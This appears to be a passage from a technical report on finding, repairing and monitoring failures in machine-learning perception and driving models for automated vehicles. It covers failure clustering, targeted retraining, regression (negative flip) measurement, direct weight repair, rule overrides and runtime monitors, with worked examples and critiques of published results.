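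The next step is to group the failures by cause. Developers can group simulated failures, as in *Dynasto* (2026), where clustering reduced roughly 200 failures to about 12 patterns for each driving system. They can also use recordings from service, as *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) proposes, and then collect data for each group. A group is useful only if its failures share a cause. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) checked this on a commercial self-driving truck system in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They grouped simulated collisions by the sensor noise that led to them, then replayed each group's typical noise and reproduced failures in the same and similar scenarios.

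With images, the difficulty is that two pictures can look alike to a person and fail for different reasons. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, devised a method called HUDD that groups images by how the network processed them. For each image that causes an error, HUDD works backwards from the wrong answer and calculates how much each neuron contributed to it. The result is a heatmap, a table of relevance scores for one layer of the network. The distance between images A and B is

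d(A, B) = √Σ(Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²

where Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are matching entries in the two heatmaps. A clustering algorithm starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups. HUDD chooses the number of groups at which splitting them further would barely make them more uniform.

One of the test networks classified a driver's gaze into eight directions. HUDD sorted the network's 5,371 errors into 16 groups, so an engineer who looked at five images from each would inspect only 80. In some groups the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. Another group contained images of eyes looking straight ahead, for which the developers had not defined a label. Retraining on more images with the same eight labels could not fix those errors, because none of the labels was correct for them.

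HUDD requires access to the network's internals. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) notes that companies often buy networks they cannot modify, and instead groups images by features extracted from the images themselves.

### Choosing the new examples

Once the groups exist, HUDD searches a large pool of unlabelled images for the ones closest to each group, so that people have to label only those. The number it selects for a group is

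(test-set size × s) × error rate × the group's share of all errors

where s is a fraction set by the labelling budget. For the gaze network, with 132,630 test images, s = 0.3 and an error rate of about 4%, this gave some 1,600 images out of 72,500 candidates. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, which gives rare causes as much weight in training as common ones.

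An engineer still has to work out what the images in a group have in common. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents a second method, SEDE, to address this. SEDE searches for simulator settings that produce images resembling a group of real failures, generates similar images that the network handles correctly, and learns a rule that separates the two sets. A rule might be "head turned by more than 60 degrees and light from an angle above 45 degrees". Engineers can use the rule to estimate how often the condition occurs or to generate as many training images of it as they need.

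The rules identified dangerous conditions. For 25 of the 26 groups, accuracy was significantly lower on images generated from the group's rule than on random images. One head-pose network was right on 87.0% of random simulated images but only 6.2% of those generated from its worst rule.

The new examples should also include cases in which the vehicle should not react. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained models that plan a car's path from camera images and a navigation instruction. They rebuilt recorded streets in 3D, then inserted a vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. Each scenario had a paired control with the same street and the same vehicle but no pedestrian. After each round of training, Luo and colleagues measured the failure rate in four bands, according to how little time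 the car had before a collision, and generated more examples for the bands with more failures. Apart from a small minimum for every band, the share of new examples for band b was

failure rate in b ÷ sum of the failure rates in all four bands

With failure rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, for example, 400 new scenarios would divide into 160, 120, 80 and 40.

Developers also need to check the labels, especially for images that are hard for people too. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in the glare, the detector learns from that image to do the same. Simulated images avoid this problem because the simulator records where it places each pedestrian, but they may not look enough like real images.

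The developer then retrains the network, usually starting from its existing weights and mixing new examples with old data. The test should use failures that were not used for training or for choosing between versions. Luo and colleagues used 100 street scenes for training, 20 for development and 20 for a held-out test.

### What targeted retraining has achieved

HUDD's results come from six networks. In the comparison below, untargeted retraining used the same number of newly labelled images as HUDD, but selected them at random. The figure for untargeted retraining is from the better of two such methods.

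| Task | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After untargeted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

Most of the improvement came from more data, since targeting added only 0.30 to 2.08 percentage points. Targeting mattered for the gaze network, which became slightly worse with untargeted retraining. The figures may overstate HUDD's benefit because Fahmy and colleagues measured accuracy on the same test set whose errors they had grouped. They also reported only overall accuracy, so it is unclear how many images the new networks misclassified that the old ones had classified correctly.

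SEDE raised the accuracy of three in-car networks by 6.07, 4.50 and 18.65 percentage points. In each experiment, Fahmy and colleagues retrained three times and kept the version that scored best on the test set, which again makes the method look better. The improvements are useful, but the two head-pose networks still reached only 56% and 70%, and a safety function could not rely on either.

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models that plan the vehicle's path. It uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to suggest why a planner failed, and a video generator to produce similar scenes for retraining. The planner UniAD's average collision rate on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. Ma and colleagues also counted failed scenes after each of three rounds of retraining.

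| Round | Still failing from the previous round | Newly failing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 22 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The three rounds fixed 16 failures (4, 6 and 6) but added 8 new ones, so the total fell from 22 to 14, a net reduction of 36%. Ma and colleagues report that their system corrects 62.5% of failures, which does not follow from these counts. In the last round, 62.5% of the previous failures (10 of 16) remained.

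Luo and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used a sealed test and checked for unnecessary braking. After five rounds, the share of tests without a predicted collision rose from 39.0% to 76.5% for the model ReCogDrive and from 26.1% to 57.9% for AutoVLA. Unnecessary braking in the control scenes never exceeded 1.3%. When they left the control scenes out of training, the collision-free share reached 94.4%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately, so judging by collisions alone would have favoured the worse model.

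The retrained models mainly learned to slow down before reaching the vehicle that hid the pedestrian. They braked only a little more once the pedestrian appeared. The fix may therefore be less effective when a pedestrian appears where there is no obvious hiding place. In trials with a real car, ReCogDrive passed safely in four of five runs, compared with one of five before retraining. This is encouraging, but five runs per version are too few to establish much.

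### Why a fix can cause new failures

A very small detector is enough to illustrate why retraining can cause new failures. Suppose it adds 0.45 to an object's score for a dark upright shape, subtracts 0.05 for glare, and reports a pedestrian if the total is at least 0.50. A pedestrian in low sun scores 0.40, so the detector misses them. A signpost in ordinary light scores 0.45, so the detector correctly ignores it.

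If retraining increases both weights by 0.10, the pedestrian scores 0.60 and the detector reports them. But the signpost now scores 0.55, so the shuttle brakes for signposts. Increasing only the glare weight by 0.10 would have brought the pedestrian to 0.50 and left the signpost at 0.45. Nothing in the training favours this solution unless the data include signposts. The same thing happens in real networks, which have millions of weights, when two kinds of image depend on some of the same weights.

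Retraining only on new examples makes a model more likely to get old cases wrong, because training no longer penalises those errors. This is known as forgetting. HUDD counters it by keeping the entire original training set, and Luo and colleagues mix in original driving data and some examples from earlier rounds. In a further experiment, they took the models that had learned to handle hidden pedestrians and trained them to stop at stop signs. The models largely kept the first skill, but they learned the second less well than when they were trained on stop signs alone. AutoVLA stopped before the line in 59.9% of cases, compared with 89.7% when it learned stop signs alone, and for ReCogDrive the figures were 35.8% and 66.7%.

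New data can also change the balance of the training set. In the SEDE experiments, adding random simulated images lowered the accuracy of two of the three networks by 2.65 and 7.32 points. Adding images selected by HUDD lowered the accuracy of the same two networks by 0.11 and 5.85 points. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the simulator for these networks rarely produced difficult images, so easy cases became over-represented. They had kept only 5% of the original simulated training images, and may have discarded difficult examples that the networks still needed.

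Finally, the rest of the vehicle may depend on the old detector's errors. Suppose the old detector often reported a nonexistent pedestrian in a single frame, so engineers made the shuttle wait for three detections in a row before braking. A new detector might score better on individual images but miss real pedestrians in every third frame, so the shuttle would never get three detections in a row and would not brake. A runtime monitor adjusted to the old detector may also need changing.

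### Negative flips

To find losses like these, the developer has to compare the two versions case by case. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. For N test cases, *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = (1/N) × number of cases with old answer correct and new answer wrong

A negative flip is a case that only the old model gets right, and a positive flip is one that only the new model gets right. The change in the number of errors is the number of negative flips minus the number of positive flips, so average accuracy can hide a regression.

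Suppose an old detector makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images and a new one makes 150, so accuracy rises from 98.0% to 98.5%. The new detector may have corrected 50 errors and introduced none, or corrected 150 and introduced 100. In the second case, the negative flip rate is 1%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), on language models, divides this rate by the new model's error rate to find the share of its errors that the update caused. In the second case, that share is two-thirds. In the last round of Ma and colleagues' experiment, it was 4 out of 14, or 29%.

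Ordinary training does not prevent negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong), because it minimises the average error and does not protect any particular case. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that robustness can regress too, as the new model may still classify an image correctly but fail on a slightly altered version that the old model could handle. Retraining on more data does not guarantee that negative flips will be avoided either. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures them in models retrained on larger datasets.

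For the retrained shuttle, with 25 low-sun misses a year and a miss rate of q in the other 950,000 encounters, the total is

total misses = 25 + 950,000 × q

| Miss rate in other conditions | Low-sun misses | Other misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (unchanged) | 25 | 9.5 | 34.5 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 25 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| About 1 in 4,050 | 25 | 234.5 | 259.5 |

If the detector's miss rate is 1 in 20,000, the shuttle has more than twice as many misses as the original calculation predicted. At about 1 in 4,050, the shuttle is no safer than before retraining, although the detector is still right in more than 99.97% of the other encounters. Such increases in the miss rate are hard to detect in a test. Over 10,000 encounters in ordinary conditions, the old detector would average 0.1 misses and one with a miss rate of 1 in 20,000 would average 0.5, so both would usually pass without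 a miss.

Accepting some regression can be reasonable, since a total of 72.5 is still 72% lower than 259.5. However, pedestrians in ordinary light are now five times as likely to be missed, and they benefit from the improvement only if they also walk there in low sun. The developer could instead keep both versions and use the new one only in low sun. This would bring the total back to 34.5 if the shuttle always selects the right version.

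### Training and testing against regressions

Developers can discourage negative flips during training by adding a penalty to the quantity that the procedure minimises:

loss = ordinary error + λ × average difference from the old model, on cases it got right

The penalty lets the new model change its answer where the old one was wrong. A larger λ preserves more of the old behaviour but may also prevent useful changes, because the new model uses the same weights for the cases the old one got right and the cases it got wrong. The penalty covers only the examples in the training data.

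Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used related safeguards for a driving model in *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*. In the final stage of training, they accepted a new example path only if it improved the overall score without worsening any of a set of protected measures. They were concerned that faster progress along the road could raise a single score even when safety got worse. They also trained the model to keep some of its current behaviour.

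The method succeeded in 440 of 658 scenes that the initial model had failed, 73 more than the standard training method used for comparison. It handled 93 scenes that the standard method failed, but failed 20 that the standard method handled. The safeguards therefore did not eliminate regressions relative to the standard method. Because the initial model had failed all 658 scenes, the test could not measure how many of its earlier successes either method lost.

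A regression test should include held-out examples of the failure, controls in which the vehicle should not react, every failure that an earlier update fixed, and a broad sample of ordinary driving. The developer should set a separate limit for each kind of case, so that a large gain in low sun cannot compensate for a loss at dusk. Luo and colleagues used separate limits when choosing between versions, rejecting any model that braked unnecessarily in more than 10% of development controls or whose error on the original driving task had grown by more than 10%.

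A retrained model also has to be tested in a closed loop, where it drives the vehicle and its mistakes affect what it sees next. In an open-loop test, developers give the model fixed images and check the path it plans, so its mistakes have no such effect. Luo and colleagues found that open-loop retraining raised one model's rate of pedestrian collisions in closed-loop tests from 35.6% to 74.9%. Updates that aren't meant to fix anything need closed-loop tests too, since a defect in how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses appeared with a software release.

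### Repairing the weights directly

Retraining gives the developer little control over which weights change. In direct model repair, the developer states what the output must be for certain inputs and calculates a change to the weights that produces that output. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents a method that changes a single layer.

The calculation would normally be difficult because changing a weight can switch later neurons on or off and alter the output abruptly. The method avoids this by keeping two copies of the weights: a fixed copy that determines which neurons are active, and an editable copy that calculates their values. The output then changes in proportion to the changes in the chosen layer, so each requirement becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard technique, can find the smallest change that satisfies all the requirements, or show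 that no change to that layer can satisfy them.

In the small detector above, let a be the change in the weight for upright shapes and b the change in the weight for glare. The requirement that the detector must report the pedestrian in low sun becomes

0.40 + a + b ≥ 0.50

If the developer states only this requirement and measures a change by the larger of a and b, the smallest repair is a = b = 0.05. The signpost's score then rises to 0.50, and the detector reports it as a pedestrian. The repair meets the requirement but causes a negative flip. To prevent this, the developer must add a second requirement for the signpost, 0.45 + a ≤ 0.45. The smallest repair is then a = 0 and b = 0.10.

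Suppose that the detector must also ignore a signpost in low sun. The signpost has the same two features as the pedestrian, so the detector always gives them equal scores, and no repair can make it detect one and ignore the other. The method would report this, and the developer would know that the detector needs another feature, such as movement. Retraining might fail without showing whether a repair exists.

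The guarantee covers the inputs that the developer listed. If the network is piecewise linear, the guarantee can also cover whole regions of inputs. The inputs of such a network divide into regions within which the output follows a linear formula, so a linear requirement that holds at every corner of a region holds throughout it. Checking every corner is practical for a network with a few inputs, such as one that advises a pilot using another aircraft's distance, direction and speed, but not for a region in which every pixel of an image can vary. A colour image of 800 by 450 pixels contains 1,080,000 values, and a box with that many dimensions has 2 to the power of 1,080,000 corners. A developer can still check a much simpler set, such as one image growing gradually brighter.

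Network size is also a limit, because a layer that connects 4,096 neurons to another 4,096 has almost 17 million weights, and each one is an unknown in the calculation. But the harder problem for a pedestrian detector is writing the requirement. "Detect this person in this image" is easy to state, but "detect every pedestrian in low sun" would require a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Vehicles use learned detectors largely because no one has such a definition.

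Later work has tried to repair behaviour more broadly, without this kind of proof. *DeepProv* (2025) changes selected neurons to make a network more resistant to images altered slightly to cause errors (adversarial inputs). On a small network that reads handwritten digits, repairs across three layers raised accuracy under one standard attack from 5.3% to 73.1%. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 97.70% to 97.11%, so for every 10,000 of these digits, the repaired network misread at least 59 that it had read correctly before. That loss is small for a digit reader, but a pedestrian detector that lost as much accuracy would perform far worse than the shuttle's.

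### Adding a rule around the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and write a rule that overrides or adjusts its behaviour. *FixDrive* (2025) generates such rules for Apollo, an open-source automated driving system. The rules are short scripts that change driving behaviour in specified situations, for example by increasing the distance to the vehicle ahead.

The evaluation tested 22 scripts on 269 official Apollo scenarios across three maps. With the scripts, Apollo completed every scenario it had completed without them, and some in which it had got stuck. In one type of scenario, it had stopped too close behind a stationary vehicle to overtake it, and keeping a larger distance solved the problem. The scripts caused no new accidents in these tests and prevented one. These results are direct evidence about regressions, but they come only from simulation and mostly from scenarios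 of everyday driving.

A rule is easier to test than a retrained model because it has no effect when its condition is not met, so engineers can read it and concentrate on the situations where it applies. But it can use only information that the vehicle already has. "Brake for pedestrians in low sun" does nothing if the detector has not reported a pedestrian. A useful rule for the shuttle would have to rely on something else, such as the sun's position. For example, the rule could be "drive at walking pace when the sun is low and directly ahead".

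## What can a runtime monitor catch?

A rule that slows the shuttle whenever the sun is low affects all 50,000 low-sun encounters a year, although the detector fails in only 250 of them. A runtime monitor should identify those 250. Nobody labels the pedestrians in the images while the shuttle drives, so the monitor can't compare the detector's output with the right answer and has to rely on indirect signs of an error.

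There are four main kinds of monitor, which differ in the signs they use.

| What the monitor checks | Example on the shuttle | A miss that it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle is inside its ODD | The shuttle exceeds 25 km/h | The detector misses someone in ordinary daylight at 20 km/h |
| Whether the input resembles the training data | The image is brighter than almost all training images | The detector misses someone in an ordinary-looking image |
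| How uncertain the model is | Several versions of the detector disagree about a shape | All versions agree that the road is empty |
| Whether the output is plausible | Radar shows an obstacle where the detector reports none | Neither sensor registers the pedestrian |

### Detection rate, false alarms and warning time

A monitor's detection rate is the share of dangerous errors that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Its warning time is the interval between the alarm and when harm would occur if the vehicle carried on.

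A monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for the vehicle to react. At 25 km/h, a shuttle that starts to brake one second after the alarm and slows at 6 m/s² needs about 11 metres to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in 1.6 seconds, so an alarm raised less than 1.6 seconds before impact cannot prevent the collision.

In the shuttle example, the monitor catches 90% of the low-sun misses in time, or 225 a year. Suppose it also raises an alarm in 1% of the encounters that the detector handles correctly. There are almost 1,000,000 of these, so the shuttle makes about 10,000 needless interventions a year, or 27 a day. The share of alarms that are real is

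225 ÷ (225 + 10,000) ≈ 2.2%

Dangerous misses are so rare that, even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms greatly outnumber them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 4,400. The operator could instead switch the monitor on only in low sun. About 500 of the harmless low-sun encounters (1%) would then trigger false alarms, so almost a third of the alarms would be real. This assumes that false alarms are no more common in low sun than at other times, which is doubtful if the monitor responds to glare.

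Most monitors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, recommend that developers specify both rates together at the start of a project instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

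Researchers often compare monitors across all thresholds using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a more alarming score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Checking the ODD

An ODD monitor compares measurements such as speed, position or visibility with limits that engineers have specified. The calculation is simple, and engineers can verify it like any other rule. The measurements often come from sensors that the ML component does not use, so a dirty camera lens does not affect a speed check.

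Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested such a monitor at the German Aerospace Center. Their ML component uses a downward-facing camera to look for people on an air taxi's landing pad. They used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people.

The detector's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10° of vertical, and marked areas of an airfield. Height was limited because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up, and speed was limited because the image may blur when the drone flies faster. Satellite positioning gave the drone's height above a standard model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor used a terrain map to work out its height above the ground.

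The team deliberately left the ODD several times during twelve flights, for example by flying at 10 and 80 metres and by tilting the camera 45°. They then labelled 587 randomly selected images.

| | All flights | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the detector found | 51% | 87% |
| Detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

This detector clearly worked better within the limits. The size of the improvement depends on the mix of flights, which the team chose, and would be smaller for a drone that seldom left its ODD. The comparison also doesn't show how many correct results the monitor would reject.

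Inside the ODD, the detector still missed 13% of the people in individual images, and an ODD monitor cannot flag those misses. A hovering aircraft can take many more images before it lands, but this helps only if the detector does not keep missing the same person. The team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot, so the flights tested what the monitors could detect, not whether they made landing safer.

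### Comparing the input with the training data

An image can satisfy every limit in the ODD and still be unlike anything in the training data. Out-of-distribution detection tests for such images. The simplest form reduces each image to a few numbers and compares them with the corresponding numbers for the training images.

Torens and colleagues used four. Brightness and saturation are averages over all pixels. The third, entropy, measures how varied the shades of grey are:

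H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. An evenly grey image has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 values equally often has an entropy of 8. The fourth number is the share of pixels at which the brightness changes sharply, which indicates how many edges the image contains. The monitor flags an image if one of its values lies at the far end of the range in the training data.

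Checking each number separately can overlook an unusual combination. Suppose bright training images usually have pale colours. An image that is fairly bright and also fairly vivid is then unusual, although neither value stands out. The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues also used, takes account of this. For two numbers that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of r, the distance d is given by

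d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

With r = −0.8, an image one standard deviation above average in brightness and one below average in vividness has a distance of about 1.1. An image one standard deviation above average in both has a distance of about 3.2.

For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a camera fault. The images' brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 without tape. A monitor could therefore have detected the blur, but only because the team had included a measure that responds to it. Milder blur would be harder to distinguish from normal images.

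Other methods learn what to compare. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It rebuilds images well when they resemble its training data, so a poor copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians, uses an autoencoder to monitor its input.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

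Out-of-distribution detection measures how unfamiliar an input is, but a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and still make an error on a familiar one. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a detector for European road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have had too few examples to learn the sign. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the training images covered well, because of how the developers trained the model. Comparing inputs with the training data can reveal the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but not the well-covered sign, which looks familiar.

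Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026) measured how much unfamiliar inputs and network errors overlap. They tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the ODD. The second used the German team's four image measures. The third recorded the ranges of values in a late layer of the network during correct detections, then rejected results whose values fell outside those ranges. The network made an error in 20% of the 2,212 synthetic test images.

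| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image measures | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have been right about 20% of the time, since 20% of the images contained errors. The first two monitors did little better. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, because together they caught almost half of the errors. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues agree that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

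The image measures were better at recognising badly degraded images. In the thickest artificial fog, the second monitor caught 96% of the network's errors. But the network was right on 71% of these images, and the monitor rejected 94% of those as well. These false alarms may be acceptable if thick fog is rare and the vehicle ought to stop in it anyway, but such a monitor would be a poor way to find the few dangerous errors in ordinary daylight.

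Failures on familiar images are even harder to catch. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether three out-of-distribution methods could predict when a detector would miss a person in everyday photographs similar to its training images. The methods' AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. On less familiar images, which included sketches, paintings and bad weather, the AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.69.

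An alarm also does not show what went wrong. Hodge and colleagues cite Humblot-Renaux and others, who tested 20 out-of-distribution detection methods and found that many could not distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier got wrong. Developers need to tell these cases apart before choosing a repair.

### Measuring the model's uncertainty

The cheapest estimate of uncertainty is the model's own confidence. A sign classifier calculates a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

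confidence in label i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ)

For example, the classifier converts raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 into confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The monitor rejects the result if the highest confidence is below a threshold. This can catch a road sign for which the classifier gives several labels similar scores. But the confidences always add up to 1 over the labels that the classifier has learned, so an object that fits none of those labels can still receive a high confidence.

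Other methods measure disagreement between several results for the same image. The results can come from several networks trained on the same task (an ensemble), or from one network run several times with different neurons switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout). If three runs give the same shape pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the result is uncertain. If all three give it 0.05, these methods detect no uncertainty, even if the shape is a person in the glare. Producing several results for every image also multiplies the computing time.

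Conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled images to choose a margin for error. For example, developers can calculate how much to enlarge a detector's boxes so that 90% of them contain the whole object. That rate holds on average for new images from the same conditions, but may not hold in sudden fog. Enlarging the boxes also doesn't help if the detector misses a person completely.

Complete misses are the main problem for the shuttle, and a detector's confidence is a poor guide to them. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested this on nuScenes driving recordings with a detector that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They checked whether the detector's highest confidence score in a frame was low when it had missed a road user. The AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. They explain that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, at least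 one of which is likely to receive a high score. The highest score is a crude measure, so this result does not rule out that better estimates of uncertainty could work.

### Checking whether the output is plausible

A plausibility check compares the output with physical limits, earlier outputs or another sensor. A pedestrian who appears to move 10 metres in a tenth of a second would be travelling at 360 km/h, so the detector has probably confused two people. If a pedestrian in the middle of an empty road disappears from one frame to the next, the detector has probably missed them.

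Checking the detector's output for consistency over time catches misses that begin partway through an encounter. The shuttle's dangerous misses pass this check because the detector consistently shows an empty road throughout the approach.

Another sensor can reveal an object that the detector missed. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a monitor that uses lidar and no machine learning. It estimates the distance and relative speed of objects in front of the car from two successive measurements, and brakes if the car is getting too close to stop in time. If the car is approaching an object 12 metres ahead at 6 m/s, the object is two seconds away, whether or not any detector has recognised it as a pedestrian.

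A distance check won't react to a person on the pavement who is about to step out, because that person is not yet in the vehicle's path. It may miss obstacles that give a weak signal or none. The monitor can also brake for something harmless, as the emergency braking system in ISO's example did for a road sign.

### Training a monitor on the model's failures

Developers can also train a separate model to recognise when the first one is likely to fail. This requires examples of failures, and Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, propose making them by degrading images. Their method has seven steps:

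1. Identify the factors that could affect the model, such as fog or water on the lens, and define ways to imitate them.
2. Apply these to a set of clear images at several strengths and in every combination.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on each degraded set.
4. Label each set with a safety level according to that accuracy.
5. Divide the labelled images into training and test data.
6. Train the monitor to predict the safety level from an image.
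7. Test it.

Their example was a classifier for speed-limit signs, which was 98% accurate on clear images. They imitated haze by mixing each pixel with the haze colour:

new value = (1 − ε) × old value + ε × haze colour

White haze (value 255) with ε = 0.4 changes a dark pixel from 50 to 132 and a light one from 200 to 222. The difference between them shrinks from 150 to 90, so the number on the sign becomes harder to read. Vardal and colleagues applied all 25 combinations of five haze levels and five blur levels to 4,110 images, producing 102,750 images.

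The study assumed that the vehicle could drive normally if the classifier's accuracy was at least 70%, would need a lower speed limit if accuracy was between 40% and 70%, and would have to end automated driving if accuracy was below 40%. Fifteen of the 25 sets fell into the first group, seven into the second and three into the third. The monitor assigned 92% of the test images to the correct group.

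That result is less impressive than it sounds. A monitor that labelled every image "normal" would have been right for 60% of them, because 15 of the 25 sets were normal. Vardal and colleagues also shuffled the degraded images before dividing them, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and the test data. More importantly, the labels describe the classifier's average accuracy on a set, not its result on a single image. The classifier could misread up to 30% of the signs in a "normal" set, and the monitor would be counted as correct if it raised no alarm for any of them. The method is therefore better suited to recognising bad conditions than to catching individual errors.

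Zimmermann and colleagues labelled each photograph according to whether the detector had missed a person in it. Their monitor converts the internal values of the detector and of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, into lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the lists. It learned to produce a small angle when the detector finds everyone and a large one when the detector misses someone. Its AUROC on familiar photographs was 0.93.

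When the monitor's threshold was set to reject about 5% of the safe photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all photographs. In bad weather the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay from running a second large network, and they did not use driving data. Everyday photographs may make the monitor's task easier, because a crowd is easy to recognise and likely to contain at least one person whom the detector misses.

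Yatbaz and colleagues ran a more relevant test. They counted a frame as a failure if the lidar detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. This happened in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. Their monitor calculates five statistics, such as the average and the maximum, for each group of values inside the detector, and examines four frames together to detect changes over time. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.70.

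| Failures caught | Other frames flagged | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

At the most sensitive of these settings, the monitor flags most of the drive, and its alarms are correct only slightly more often than random flagging would be. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using it as supporting evidence alongside other checks. Not every failure in this test was dangerous, since a missed car 50 metres away may not matter at low speed. A monitor trained to detect only dangerous misses might perform better or worse, but it would have far fewer training examples.

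Yatbaz and colleagues also trained versions of the monitor to predict failures in later frames. Predictions for half a second ahead were about as good as those for the current frame, and at 2.5 seconds the AUROC was still 0.67. Some of these predictions may only reflect failures that had already begun, because a detector that misses a cyclist now may well still be missing them 2.5 seconds later. The result therefore does not show that the monitor gives 2.5 seconds of warning.

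### When the model and the monitor fail together

A monitor is useful only if it works when the model fails. The probability of an uncaught error is

P(model fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the model has failed)

The second probability can be much higher than the monitor's general failure rate. In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, the strongest image noise made the network fail on 82% of images. The monitor that checked the network's internal values caught only 6% of these errors, because the noise had disturbed the values it relied on. The image measures, which did not depend on the network, caught all the errors, but only by rejecting every image.

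According to Hodge and colleagues, a monitor built into the model saves computing time, but its performance depends on the model's. A separate monitor can be more independent but needs extra computation. Using a different sensor for the monitor reduces the dependence further, since glare that blinds a camera may leave a radar unaffected.

Even a monitor with its own sensor can become less effective when developers improve the model. Terrosi and colleagues showed this in the driving simulator CARLA, where a neural network drove the car and a lidar monitor could apply the brakes. They saved five versions of the network during training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

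Each version of the network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same actions with the monitor and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the situation that led to the crash. The fifth version was safer than the second when each drove alone, but crashed more often than the second when both had the monitor.

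| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor (version 2 → 5) | Crashes that the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
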